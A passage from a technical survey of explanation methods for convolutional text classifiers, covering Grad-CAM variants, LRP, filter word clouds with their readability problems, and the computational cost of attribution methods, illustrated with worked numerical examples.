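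Averaging the gradients can also cause errors. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, point out that Grad-CAM gives every position in a map the same weight, even when the network does not. If the final layer has a separate weight for each position, the same feature can raise the score in one place and lower it in another. Grad-CAM blurs these differences and can highlight places that the network did not use. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each value by its own gradient:

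Hₖ(i) = Σⱼ ∂sₖ/∂Aᵢⱼ · Aᵢⱼ

Average pooling over the whole text avoids the problem because every position in a map receives the same gradient, whatever layers come afterwards. Averaging the gradients therefore loses no information.

### Legal sentences

Górski, Ramakrishna and Nowosielski (2020), in *Towards Grad-CAM Based Explainability in a Legal Text Processing Pipeline*, applied Grad-CAM to a text CNN with one convolutional layer, average pooling and fully connected layers. One of their two datasets consisted of sentences from 50 decisions on American veterans' disability claims. The network sorted these sentences into six roles, such as evidence, reasoning and legal rule. The heatmap was strongest at "medical records" for a sentence that the network correctly labelled as evidence, but had no clear peak for one that it misclassified.

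Górski and colleagues compared word vectors by measuring how widely each heatmap spread, defined as the fraction of words whose value exceeds a set percentage of the heatmap's maximum. In the map above, two of the three positions exceed 15% of the maximum, 2.025. On the veterans' sentences, the average at this threshold was 0.53 with the Google News vectors, 0.60 with Law2vec, a set of vectors trained on legal texts, and 0.67 with vectors from DistilBERT, a small transformer. They concluded that the CNN tends to use more of the sentence with DistilBERT. At a threshold of 50%, however, the spread was wider with Law2vec (0.42) than with DistilBERT (0.38).

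A wide spread is also hard to interpret with DistilBERT, because each word's vector already contains information from the rest of the sentence. A position may therefore be highlighted because of a word elsewhere in the sentence.

Górski and colleagues also used the heatmaps to shorten sentences. They collected the words with the highest values during training and passed only those words to the network at test time. Accuracy stayed at about 0.70 with the Google News vectors and 0.85 with DistilBERT. In the one example they give, the list removed only "unmistakable" from the end of a ten-word sentence. The stable accuracy would be good evidence that the discarded words were unnecessary only if the list had removed many of them. A random list of the same length would have been a useful comparison.

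### Fake news

*Combining vagueness detection with deep learning to identify fake news* (Guélorget, Icard and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier built to suit CAM. It has three convolutional layers, each with 128 filters of width 5, followed by average pooling over the whole text and a softmax layer. Padding the text with blank positions at both ends gives the last convolutional layer exactly one position per word. Each word has a fixed input vector. Guélorget and colleagues decided against transformer vectors because these would bring in the influence of neighbouring words without explaining it.

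They trained the network on more than 36,000 news articles to separate "biased" from "legitimate" ones. It reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.955 on held-out articles from the same collections. They kept the negative values in the maps, so a word could count towards either class, and averaged each word's values over all its occurrences. Among adjectives and adverbs, "disgusting" averaged 61.5 towards "biased" over 231 occurrences, and "racist" averaged 32.3 over 971. These figures look large because the CAM formula doesn't divide by T. In a 500-word article, a value of 61.5 adds only about 0.12 to the class score.

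Many of the words at the "biased" end are strong judgements, which supports the idea that the network learned something about opinionated language. But the other end of the list includes names such as "Emily", "Carly", "Experian" and "vSphere", which software had mistaken for adjectives or adverbs and which are no evidence that an article is accurate. Some of the collections contained only articles of one class, so the network could have learned to recognise their usual subjects. Guélorget and colleagues say that a common objection to fake-news classifiers is that they overfit to particular topics, and they present the word scores as a way to investigate this problem.

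### How many words lie behind one position

Even one convolutional layer scores n-grams, although a heatmap that colours single words suggests that each value belongs to one word. In the worked example, the value of 2.025 belongs to "not good". Labelling each two-word n-gram by its first word would assign 2.025 to "not" and 0.575 to "was". Labelling it by its last word would assign 2.025 to "good" and 0.575 to "not", even though the network and its calculation would be the same.

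Additional layers widen the gap between positions and words. The stretch of text that can affect one position is called its receptive field. With L layers of filters of width n that move one word at a time, it covers

1 + L(n − 1)

words. For the fake-news classifier, this is 1 + 3 × 4 = 13, so a word's score can depend on the six words on either side. The middle word usually has more influence, but not overwhelmingly so. Of the 125 routes through the three layers to one position, 19 start at the middle word and one starts at each of the outermost words. The learned weights determine how much each route carries.

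Averages for rare words are hard to trust. The highest value in the list from Guélorget and colleagues was 80.4, for "sociable", which occurred only 32 times, so the value could come from a phrase that often surrounds the word. Much deeper networks make the problem worse. For instance, *Grad-CAM-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence Related to Medical Text Processing* (2023) applies Grad-CAM to clinical texts classified by ResNet, a deep network designed for images.

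In networks without padding, each layer's output is shorter than its input, so the maps end up shorter than the text. *SIDU-TXT* (Jahromi, Muddamsetty and colleagues, 2024) uses interpolation to stretch the maps to the length of the text for its own explanation method, which also starts from the feature maps of a text CNN with average pooling. Stretching gives every word a value, but it shifts some values away from the n-grams that produced them.

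### Grad-CAM on the characters of phishing emails

A recent application uses characters instead of words. In *Every Character Counts*, Chiper and Ionescu (2025) trained a CNN and two recurrent networks, which process text in order, to detect phishing emails. They combined 11 collections containing 227,973 emails and used up to 1,500 characters of each. The CNN has three layers with filters of widths 5, 3 and 1, so if there is no pooling between them, each output of the third layer covers seven characters. However, the CNN also rescales its feature maps using averages over the whole email, so a value can depend on characters much further away.

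In phishing emails that the networks caught, Grad-CAM highlighted web addresses, HTML tags and capitalised phrases such as "CLICK HERE". The most useful heatmap was for a legitimate email containing program code, which was misclassified as phishing, apparently because its many symbols and capitals resembled those of a phishing email. Training on more legitimate emails that contain code might prevent such errors. But Chiper and Ionescu show only a few heatmaps, don't name the network behind each one, and did not measure how accurate the heatmaps were.

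The CNN was the weakest of the three classifiers. The two recurrent networks reached accuracies of 97.7% and 96.6% on unaltered emails. Chiper and Ionescu report an accuracy of 93.7% for the CNN but a weighted recall of 75.8%. These two measures should be equal by definition, so the CNN's real accuracy is uncertain.

### Why max-pooling needs a different version

Max-pooling passes a gradient only to the n-gram that the filter picked, but Grad-CAM averages it over all the positions and applies the result to the entire map. Positions that had no influence on the score can therefore receive credit. For the original worked example, with max-pooling and a class score of 2.2, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give these values:

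| Method | "service was" | "was not" | "not good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| HiResCAM | 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Grad-CAM assigns relevance to "was not", which no filter selected, and none to "service was", which contributed 0.2. Rescaling the heatmap would not correct either error. HiResCAM returns each n-gram's actual contribution because it uses each gradient only at the position where it occurs. Guélorget and colleagues write that CAM can be used with either kind of pooling, but with max-pooling the CAM formula has the same fault as Grad-CAM.

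### Grad-CAM-Text

A year before HiResCAM, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni adapted Grad-CAM to text CNNs that use max-pooling. Their three-step method, Grad-CAM-Text, starts from the pooled features instead of the feature maps.

1. Calculate the effect of each feature j on class k, which is its value times its gradient if the gradient is positive, and zero otherwise:

   Eₖⱼ = max(0, ∂sₖ/∂pⱼ) · pⱼ

2. Credit the full effect to every word in the n-gram that the filter picked. A word's total is the sum of Eₖⱼ over all the filters whose n-gram contains it.

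3. Add up the word totals in each n-gram that at least one filter picked. The n-grams with the highest sums become the evidence, provided that they don't overlap.

To find counter-evidence, Grad-CAM-Text keeps the negative gradients instead of the positive ones and uses their absolute size.

In the worked example, the gradients are the output weights. Filter A has a negative weight, so its effect is 0. Filter B has an effect of 1.0 × 3.0 = 3.0, and filter C has an effect of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Each word of "not good" receives 3.0, and each word of "service was" receives 0.2. The phrases total 6.0 and 0.4, so "not good" ranks first in the evidence for a negative review. For the counter-evidence, only filter A has an effect, which is 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0. Filter A also selected "not good", so each of those words receives 1.0 and the phrase appears on both lists.

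This correctly reflects the opposite effects of filters A and B, though a reader might take it for a mistake. Grad-CAM would hide the conflict because it adds up the filters' maps before removing negative values, while Grad-CAM-Text removes them from each filter's map separately.

The third step favours long phrases. A filter's effect counts once for each word in its n-gram, so a four-word filter adds twice as much to its phrase as a two-word filter with the same effect. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's network had filters of two, three and four words. In their Amazon example, all six phrases that Grad-CAM-Text selected had four words, counting punctuation marks.

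That example was a lukewarm review of a kitchen tool, which the network classified as positive with a probability of only 0.514. The reviewer complained that the handles "didn't fit comfortably in my hand", but Grad-CAM-Text listed "comfortably in my hand" as evidence for a positive review. This explanation could be accurate, absurd as it sounds, if one of the network's filters responded to those four words without the negation before them. Grad-CAM-Text listed "not what I wanted" as counter-evidence, whereas the same phrase appeared as evidence for a positive review when Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni ranked n-grams by the sum of their words' LRP relevances.

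### Comparing Grad-CAM-Text with LRP

With a single linear layer, the two methods begin with the same numbers, the relevances Rⱼ = Wₖⱼpⱼ. A feature's value is never negative, so its effect in Grad-CAM-Text is simply

Eₖⱼ = max(0, Rⱼ)

and the counter-evidence is max(0, −Rⱼ). In the worked example, the features' effects are 3.2 for the class and 1.0 against it, and the difference is the class score of 2.2. The methods part ways when they divide a feature's share among the words:

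| Word | LRP | Grad-CAM-Text, evidence | Grad-CAM-Text, counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "service" | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "was" | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "not" | 2.25 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| "good" | −0.25 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 2.2 | 6.4 | 2.0 |

LRP splits each filter's share of the class score between the words the filter covers, whereas Grad-CAM-Text counts the full share for each of those words. Every filter in the example covers two words, so the difference between the two Grad-CAM-Text sums is 4.4, twice the class score of 2.2. If the filters have different widths, the sums have no fixed relationship to the class score. The total of 3.0 for "not" therefore can't be read as a portion of the class score.

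LRP can show which word in a phrase mattered more. "Not" received 2.0 of filter B's 3.0 points, a detail that Grad-CAM-Text discards. But LRP can also split phrases that are meaningful only as a whole, and the −0.25 for "good" hides the word's part in the most important phrase in the text. Grad-CAM-Text keeps the phrase intact and reports the evidence on each side separately. In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's tests, people guessed the predicted class better from its phrases than from LRP's.

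Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze use LRP only as far back as the features, then assign each feature's relevance to its n-gram as a whole. With LRP's basic rule, this gives 2.0 for "not good" and 0.2 for "service was", the same as HiResCAM. The total is right and the phrases stay intact, but the result doesn't show that the 2.0 combines 3.0 for the class and 1.0 against it. Reporting the two parts side by side would show this without counting any contribution twice.

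### What hidden layers change

The agreement on features also holds when a text CNN has hidden ReLU layers, because the proof that LRP equals gradient times input covers them too. Grad-CAM-Text still separates the positive results from the negative ones.

Both methods become less reliable at predicting how the score would change if a phrase were missing. Suppose the worked example had one hidden unit, which subtracts filter A's feature from filter B's and then applies a ReLU. With features of 2.0 for A and 3.0 for B, the unit outputs 1.0, which is the class score. The gradient is 1 for filter B and −1 for filter A, so both methods assign 3.0 to filter B. But setting filter B's feature to zero would lower the score by only 1.0, because the ReLU stops the score from falling below zero.

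If filter A's feature were 3.5, the unit would output zero and pass no gradient back. Neither method would then assign anything to either filter, even though both filters had responded strongly to the text. So an explanation with no highlighted phrases can mean that strong opposing evidence cancelled out.

Hidden layers also allow the same filter to supply evidence for a negative review in one text and against it in another. With a single linear layer, a filter's output weight has the same sign in every text, but with a hidden layer, the gradient depends on which units are active.

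## Building word clouds from relevance scores

LRP and Grad-CAM-Text explain one prediction at a time, while word clouds combine the results from many texts. Some clouds summarise a class, for example by showing which words contribute most to "negative review" predictions across a collection. Others summarise a single filter by showing which n-grams it selects.

### Word lists for a class

In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras and colleagues compiled word lists for newsgroup topics. For each list, they chose one topic, ran LRP for that topic on all 7,532 test posts, including posts on other topics, and ranked the words by relevance. The preprint gives the top thirty words for each of three topics, and the journal version gives the top twenty.

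The text CNN's list for space begins with "spacecraft" (11.0), "orbit" (10.8), "NASA" (8.6) and "Mars" (7.8). Its list for medicine begins with "symptoms" (7.3) and "treatments" (6.6). Some listed words, such as "SMOS" in the space list, never occurred in the training posts. The CNN can still score them because its word vectors come from a much larger collection of text. A new word whose vector resembles those of familiar space words gets similar slot scores.

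Arras and colleagues made the same lists for a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that gives each word in its vocabulary one weight per topic. The SVM was almost as accurate as the CNN (80.1% against 80.2%), but its lists contained some odd entries. The names "pat", "henry" and "nicho" ranked 7th, 13th and 20th for space, and "she" ranked 20th for medicine. In the training posts, 79% of the 201 occurrences of "henry" were in posts about space, and "nicho" appeared in only nine posts, all about space. The word "she" occurred 18 times in a single medical test post.

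Arras and colleagues judged the CNN better at identifying relevant words, though they called this judgement subjective. But the names in the SVM's word cloud may accurately explain its predictions, since the SVM could have learned who usually wrote about space. Text CNNs can learn names too. In *FIND*, a paper on repairing text classifiers, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) trained CNNs to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in the same newsgroup collection. Names such as "Keith" and "Schneider" were prominent in the resulting word clouds.

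The lists rank words by the highest relevance they reached anywhere in the test posts, so one unusual post can put a word near the top. This ranking also hides differences between explanation methods. In the journal version, Arras and colleagues found no qualitative difference between the lists from LRP and those from sensitivity analysis, which doesn't distinguish words that count for a class from words that count against it. Yet when the methods were compared on each of 1,165 posts, they gave the same top word in 81.9% of posts but the same top four words in only 4.0%. A sensible list for a class is therefore weak evidence that a method explains single predictions well.

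### Adding up relevance over texts

Horn, Arras and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring text datasets by visualizing relevant words*, drew word clouds from LRP scores that they added up over all the texts in a class. They used a linear SVM because it takes minutes to train, whereas a CNN typically takes hours. For a linear classifier, the total relevance of word i for class c is

r(i) = Σₖ (wᵢ xₖᵢ + b/T)

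The sum runs over the texts k that belong to the class. The number xₖᵢ is a weighted count of the word in text k, wᵢ is the word's weight for the class, b is the bias and T is the number of words in the vocabulary. Every word gets the same share of the bias, so the bias doesn't affect the ranking.

A word with a large weight may occur in very few texts, so Horn and colleagues did not rank words by weight alone. Adding up a word's relevance across texts also gives a different ranking from taking its maximum. Suppose one word has a relevance of 8 in a single text, and another has 0.5 in each of 80 texts. The first has the higher maximum, but the second has the higher total, 40 compared with 8. The average per occurrence, which Guélorget and colleagues used for fake news, also ranks the first word higher. The total shows which words influence the class as a whole, while the maximum and the average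 can bring out rare words with strong effects.

The same sum works for a text CNN. For the two texts from the worked example, "service was not good" and "service was good", the total relevance for a negative review is 2.25 for "not", 0.30 for "service", 0.10 for "was" and −0.50 for "good". Font size can't be negative, so "good" needs a different colour or a second cloud.

Horn and colleagues tested their clouds on 10,000 paragraphs from papers about ten types of cancer. One SVM identified the type of cancer with 95% accuracy, and another identified the section of the paper with 89.8% accuracy. For lung cancer, a cloud made only from weighted word counts prominently showed "patients", which doesn't help distinguish between cancers. The LRP cloud was more characteristic of lung cancer, although "patients" remained fairly large because its high count made up for a low weight. The names of other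 cancers received negative relevance. When the classes were sections, the clouds showed references to tables and figures for results and phrases such as "our study" for discussions. Class clouds thus show what separates the classes, which may be only a small part of what the texts are about.

Horn and colleagues also tried a method without a classifier, which compares how many texts in one class contain a word with how many in the other classes do. They preferred it for finding trends in news articles because it works even with very small groups of texts. They warn that LRP scores are meaningless if the classifier is inaccurate. This applies to word clouds meant to describe the texts, but a cloud meant to explain why a classifier performs badly should show its mistaken associations.

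### Clouds for a single filter

A class cloud mixes the effects of all the filters. In FIND, which is short for Feature Investigation and Disabling, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues instead made one cloud per filter, so that people could identify faulty features and switch them off. Their networks had 30 filters, ten each for n-grams of two, three and four words. The procedure is simple:

1. Run a training text through the network.
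2. For each filter, record the n-gram that max-pooling kept and its value.
3. Repeat these steps for every training text.
4. For each filter, draw the recorded n-grams in font sizes that correspond to their values.

One of their clouds, for a two-word filter, includes "love love", "love my" and "loves his". For the two texts in the worked example, the clouds would contain these n-grams:

| Filter | N-grams and values |
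|---|---|
| A | "was good" 2.7, "not good" 2.0 |
| B | "not good" 3.0, "was good" 1.1 |
| C | "service was" 0.8 |

The clouds for filters A and B contain the same two phrases, even though the filters have opposite effects on the class score. Only the font sizes suggest that A responds mainly to "good" and B to "not good".

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues describe their procedure as equivalent to LRP, with the feature instead of the class score as the starting point. The relevance of feature j is set to its own value pⱼ, and all other features get zero. If there is no bias, the score of the winning n-gram is also pⱼ, so LRP gives each of its words

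slot score / pⱼ × pⱼ = slot score

Every word outside the n-gram receives zero relevance, so extracting the words with non-zero relevance recovers the n-gram, except for any word whose slot score is exactly zero. The relevances of the extracted words add up to the n-gram's value.

LRP adds little here because the network has already identified the n-gram and calculated its value. LRP could add only a breakdown of that value by word, which the clouds omit. For instance, the filter A cloud doesn't show that "good" contributes 2.5 to "not good" while "not" subtracts 0.5.

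*Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling*, by Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2019), keeps this division. Their method traces each pooled value back to its n-gram and splits it among the words in proportion to their slot scores, much as LRP does. It also splits the filter's bias in those proportions. If filter B had a bias of 1.0, the method would divide its value of 4.0 for "not good" into 2.67 for "not" and 1.33 for "good".

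### What filters respond to

A cloud is easiest to interpret if its filter looks for one kind of phrase. Jacovi and colleagues found that many filters don't work this way. They trained text CNNs on three collections of reviews and examined the slot scores of the n-grams that each filter ranked highest. These are some of the scores from a filter in the network for electronic products:

| N-gram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Total |
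|---|---|---|---|---|
| "still working perfect" | 1.58 | 1.22 | 3.62 | 6.42 |
| "isolation proves invaluable" | 0.39 | 1.03 | 4.19 | 5.61 |
| "works as good" | 1.91 | 1.45 | 2.08 | 5.44 |
| "still holding strong" | 1.58 | 1.81 | 1.98 | 5.37 |
| Best word for each slot: "saves", "delight", "invaluable" | 2.52 | 2.29 | 4.19 | 9.00 |

"Still working perfect" was the filter's highest-scoring n-gram in real text, but most of its score came from "perfect". Combining the highest-scoring word for each slot gives "saves delight invaluable", which would score 9.00 but is unlikely to appear in a review. The best real n-gram scored 30% less than the best possible combination, on average across all the filters in this network. Jacovi and colleagues investigated two explanations for this gap.

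One explanation is that a filter detects several families of n-grams, each of which relies on different slots. Jacovi and colleagues grouped n-grams with similar patterns of slot scores. For a filter trained on Yelp reviews, one group contained 83% of the n-grams, including "was super intriguing" and "am so grateful", and the third slot usually scored highest. The other 17% were phrases such as "go wrong when", where the first two slots contributed most of the score. The filter counted towards positive reviews, which makes sense because "go wrong" mostly appeared in phrases such as "can't go wrong".

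The other explanation is that some slots mainly rule words out. To find such cases, Jacovi and colleagues took high-scoring n-grams and looked for low-scoring ones that differed by a single word. The filter that gave "is not good" such a low score also gave "am not satisfied" 3.69, compared with 9.26 for "am very satisfied". "Am very disappointed" scored 2.3. The filter therefore responded to satisfaction and also suppressed its negation.

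### Accidental n-grams and purity

Jacovi and colleagues call a winning n-gram accidental if the filter picked it only because nothing else in the text scored higher, and deliberate if its score was high. To separate them, they first assigned each filter to the class for which its feature has the largest output weight. They then defined the purity of filter f at a threshold t as

purity(f, t) = N(value ≥ t and prediction = class of f) / N(value ≥ t)

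Here N is the number of texts that meet the condition. If a filter for negative reviews reaches the threshold in eight texts and the network classifies six of them as negative, the purity is 0.75.

For each filter, Jacovi and colleagues chose the lowest threshold with a purity of at least 0.75 and set all values below it to zero. In the movie review network, this removed about 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its values, so that filter was almost unnecessary.

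This is good evidence that many of the n-grams in an explanation don't matter to the network's accuracy. It doesn't show that every removed n-gram was accidental, since Jacovi and colleagues removed them all at once and measured only the overall result. Purity also measures agreement with the network's prediction, which other filters may have caused. The more filters a network has, the less any single one tends to agree with the prediction, so the right threshold varies between networks.

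### What a cloud leaves out

These findings mean that a filter's word cloud can be accurate but misleading. Accidental n-grams have low values, so most appear in small type. But word-cloud software usually scales its fonts to the highest value in each cloud, so a filter that never responds strongly can still have n-grams printed as large as any other filter's. Applying a purity threshold before drawing the cloud would leave such a filter with few or no n-grams.

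Showing several families of n-grams in one cloud can make a filter look inconsistent. In the Yelp example, "go wrong pairing" would appear next to "am so grateful", with no sign that the filter detects them through different slots. Drawing a separate cloud for each family would solve this, but it would not explain why "go wrong" is positive, because "can't" lies outside the three-word n-gram. Readers would need to see a few of the original sentences to understand that.

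The cloud shows little of the evidence that lowers a filter's score, because max-pooling rarely selects n-grams with low scores. Colouring words by their slot scores would reveal some of it, such as the −0.5 for "not" in filter A's "not good". The strongest negative slot scores are usually in n-grams that were never recorded, so finding them requires a search like the one by Jacovi and colleagues. A second cloud could then show the words that most reduce the filter's score.

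Font size in FIND's clouds also doesn't show how often a filter picked an n-gram. A filter gives the same n-gram the same score in every text, so a phrase that scores 6 and occurs in one text appears larger than a phrase that scores 3 and was picked in 200 texts. People used to word clouds based on frequency could easily misread the sizes.

The cloud also omits the weight that the next layer gives the feature. A filter with convincing phrases may barely influence the prediction or support the wrong class. In one of the networks in FIND, some people thought a feature's cloud suggested positive reviews. The feature's output weight was 0.209 for the positive class and 0.385 for the negative class, so on balance it made a negative prediction more likely.

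If the network has a single linear layer, both frequency and weight can be restored by multiplying an n-gram's value by its output weight and by the number of texts in which the filter picked it. The result is the n-gram's total contribution to the class score. With two classes, the calculation should use the difference between the output weights. The phrase with a value of 3 would then count for 600 times the weight, and the rare phrase for 6 times. This shows what the filter does to predictions, while the original cloud better shows what the filter responds to most strongly. With a hidden layer, a feature has no fixed output weight, so its contributions have to come from LRP on each text.

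Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues mention that the clouds may also reveal sensitive parts of the training texts to people who inspect them. None of these changes to the display would remove that risk.

### Clouds for recurrent networks

Recurrent networks update a set of hidden values after each word they read. In an appendix to FIND, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested word clouds on a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions. Each direction had 15 hidden units, and each of the 30 features was one unit's highest value anywhere in the text. That value can depend on every word the network has read so far, so there is no short n-gram to extract. LRP is useful here because it divides the value among the words.

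The features of an ordinary LSTM can be negative, unlike those of a text CNN with ReLUs, so each LSTM feature needed two word clouds. The first contained the three words with the highest positive relevance in each training text, and the second contained the three with the most negative. People should associate the first cloud with the class the feature supports and the second with the opposite class.

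To test the clouds, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues asked people to judge which class each one suggested. They ranked the features by how well these answers matched the network's weights, then disabled ten features at a time. If the clouds were accurate, disabling the top ten should have done the most damage. The table shows the macro F1 score, which is F1 averaged over the classes:

| Features disabled | Yelp reviews | Amazon products |
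|---|---|---|
| None | 0.799 | 0.820 |
| Top ten | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Middle ten | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| Bottom ten | 0.793 | 0.817 |

On Yelp reviews, disabling the middle group did more damage than disabling the top group. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that the clouds may not have described the features accurately. Words that were important together, such as "not" and "good", could appear far apart in a cloud, which didn't show their order.

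The evidence against the word clouds is weaker than it first appears. On Amazon products, the groups ranked in the expected order, though the top and middle groups were close. On Yelp reviews, disabling any 20 of the three groups' 30 features lowered the score by at most 0.036, so the features were largely interchangeable. With differences this small, even a perfect description of a feature would not predict well how much the score drops without it.

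Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues propose using ReLUs inside the LSTM, which would keep the features non-negative, so one word cloud would be enough. Their released code supports only text CNNs.

### How well people read word clouds

Even a word cloud with the right contents is useful only if people can read it. In *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding* (2018), Alexander, Chang and colleagues tested how well people compare font sizes, using 12 experiments with 301 participants. They highlighted two words in a cloud and asked which had the larger font. In the experiments on word length, average accuracy was consistently near or above 90%, even though the fonts differed by only a few pixels.

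When two words had the same font size, participants chose the longer one 59% of the time. They chose words with tall letters, such as "b" and "p", over words without them 67% of the time. Accuracy was lowest, close to chance, when a word's shape was misleading and the font sizes were almost equal. Further tests indicated that a word's width matters, not its number of letters. Placing each word in a box whose size depended only on the font size improved accuracy.

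Phrases vary more in width than single words, so this bias could be stronger in clouds of n-grams. In a filter's cloud, "absolutely gorgeous" might look more important than "so good" even if both have the same value. However, Alexander and colleagues did not test phrases, and they explained to participants the difference between font size and the area a word covers. People without such instructions may do worse. *Lifting the Fog on Word Clouds* points out that readers tend to compare areas, while most software makes letter height proportional to the value. Doubling the value doubles a word's height and width, which quadruples its area.

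Some people don't know what the size of a word means in a word cloud. *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) cites a survey of users of Wordle, a website for making word clouds, in which 35% of men and 49% of women under 20 did not know that font size showed frequency. In a filter's cloud, size shows the strength of the filter's response, which is even less familiar.

Understanding a cloud also takes much more than comparing two fonts. Felix, Franconeri and Bertini (2017), in *Taking Word Clouds Apart*, ran four studies of different ways to display keywords and found that the best design depended strongly on the task. They also reviewed earlier experiments, which showed that people mostly scan clouds instead of reading them word by word, and remember large words better. In one experiment, a simple list was best for working out the general topic. In another, a list sorted by frequency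 did as well as a cloud.

In FIND, people have to decide which class a filter's phrases suggest, which is close to recognising a general topic. A sorted list of n-grams with their values might therefore work just as well, and it could also show slot scores and frequencies. These experiments used keywords from ordinary texts, though, so the results may not hold for filters. *Word Clouds in the Wild* (2022), a survey of journalists and researchers in the digital humanities, found that word clouds were still popular, though less so than in the mid-2010s. It recommends more experiments on how font size, colour and position affect how well people find the largest words, recognise groups and understand the gist.

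### Other summaries of filters

Jacovi and colleagues propose a fuller description of each filter. It gives the class the filter supports, its threshold, its purity and the share of its values that pass the threshold. It also lists the top n-grams in each group with their slot scores, and the similar n-grams the filter suppresses. This covers most of what a cloud omits, but a person can't take it in at a glance.

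Marzban and Crick (2021), in *Interpreting Convolutional Networks Trained on Textual Data*, went in the opposite direction and reduced all the filters to one number per word:

importance(word) = Σ over filters Σ over slots (slot score of the word)

They applied this to the first layer of a CNN trained on movie reviews, then trained new networks using only the most important words. With 5% of the vocabulary, or 1,169 words, test accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 83.2% for the full vocabulary. A random 5% of the words did much worse, so the ranking is a good way to shrink the vocabulary.

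A word's total score explains much less about the filters. In the worked example, "not" scores −0.5, 2.0 and 0 in the first slots of filters A, B and C, and −0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in their second slots. The total of 1.7 combines positive and negative scores from different positions. The total also ignores the output weights, so it can't show which class a word supports.

*Word Clouds as Common Voices* (2025) uses a language model to extract themes from interviews and sizes each theme by how many participants mentioned it, so that one idea isn't split among several phrasings. For a filter, the same method could combine "had no issues" and "had no problems" into one entry, sized by the number of texts that contain either phrase. But a filter responds to particular words in particular slots, and a language model might group phrases that the filter scores very differently. Each theme would have to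 be checked against the slot scores to confirm that it describes the filter and not just similarities found by the language model.

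## What the explanations cost in computation and human time

Explaining one prediction can take one extra calculation or several thousand, depending on the method. The simplest way to compare methods is to count passes through the network. A forward pass calculates class scores from the words, and a backward pass carries gradients or relevance from a class score back towards the words. LRP and gradient times input each need one forward and one backward pass.

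### Methods that work backwards from the score

Grad-CAM-Text takes slightly less computation than LRP because its backward pass stops at the features. Both methods go back through the hidden layer, which takes about 22,500 multiplications in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's network. LRP then needs about 90,000 more to reach the word vectors. In a network with a single linear layer, the gradients are the output weights, so Grad-CAM-Text needs no backward pass.

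DeepLIFT explains the difference between the class score of the text and that of a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of evidence. Poerner and colleagues used a baseline in which every word vector is zero. Without the stabiliser, their version of the rule is

Rₘ = Σₜ (aₘ − a′ₘ)wₘₜ / (zₜ − z′ₜ) · Rₜ

where a′ₘ and z′ₜ are the values that the baseline produces. This is LRP's basic rule with every value replaced by its difference from the baseline. It takes one extra forward pass, for the baseline. If all texts have the same padded length, they share the same all-zero baseline, so one extra pass is enough for a whole collection.

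Integrated gradients also uses a baseline, but it averages the gradient over many points between the baseline and the text:

R(x) = (x − x′) · (1/M) Σₘ g(x′ + (m/M)(x − x′))

Here x is a number in a word vector, x′ is its baseline value, g is the gradient of the class score and M is the number of steps. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass. Poerner and colleagues used 50 steps. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) gives a usual range of 20 to 1,000 for transformers.

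The extra steps in integrated gradients help when the gradient changes between the baseline and the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, uses the example of the function x₁x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. Gradient times input assigns 1 to each input, a total of 2, although the output is 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) assigns ½ to each. With a baseline of (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first input and 1 to the second, so the result also depends on the baseline.

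In a text CNN without biases, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives the same result as gradient times input, despite the extra passes. Shrinking every word vector by the same factor shrinks every n-gram's score by that factor, so the filters pick the same n-grams at every step and the gradient never changes. DeepLIFT also gives this result, because all its baseline values are zero. In the worked example, both methods would give "not" a relevance of 2.25, as LRP does. Biases can make the results differ.

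### Methods that alter the text

Occlusion replaces one word at a time with a vector of zeros and records how much the class score falls. It needs one forward pass for each word and one for the original text, but no backward pass. For "service was not good", five passes give these results:

| | "service" | "was" | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.125 | 0.05 | 2.25 | 0.2 |
| LRP | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.25 | −0.25 |

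The two methods give "good" opposite signs. When a blank replaces the word, filter A responds to "service was" instead, and its counter-evidence shrinks from 1.0 to 0.2. Filter B still responds to "not" followed by a blank, so its contribution falls only from 3.0 to 2.0. The score therefore drops by 0.2. Deleting "good" lowers the score by 1.7, because no blank remains for filter B to pair with "not". Poerner and colleagues call this deletion omission, and it needs the same number of passes.

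LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes several words at once. It works in three steps:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. The model's weights are the relevances.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the network, so it works with any classifier. The computation it requires depends on the number of altered copies of the text that the classifier must process, which was 5,000 in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study.

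Removing words at random breaks up the phrases that a text CNN responds to. Poerner and colleagues therefore developed LIMSSE, which fits its linear model to random substrings of one to six consecutive words. They used 3,000 samples per text. A text of 150 words has only 885 different substrings of these lengths, so if the software saved the result for each one, it would need at most 885 passes through the classifier.

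SHAP methods are based on the Shapley value, a word's average effect when it is added to every possible combination of the other words. A text with d words has 2ᵈ combinations, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the exact calculation generally infeasible above 20 features. For longer texts, SHAP methods usually sample the combinations, much as LIME does.

### A count for one network

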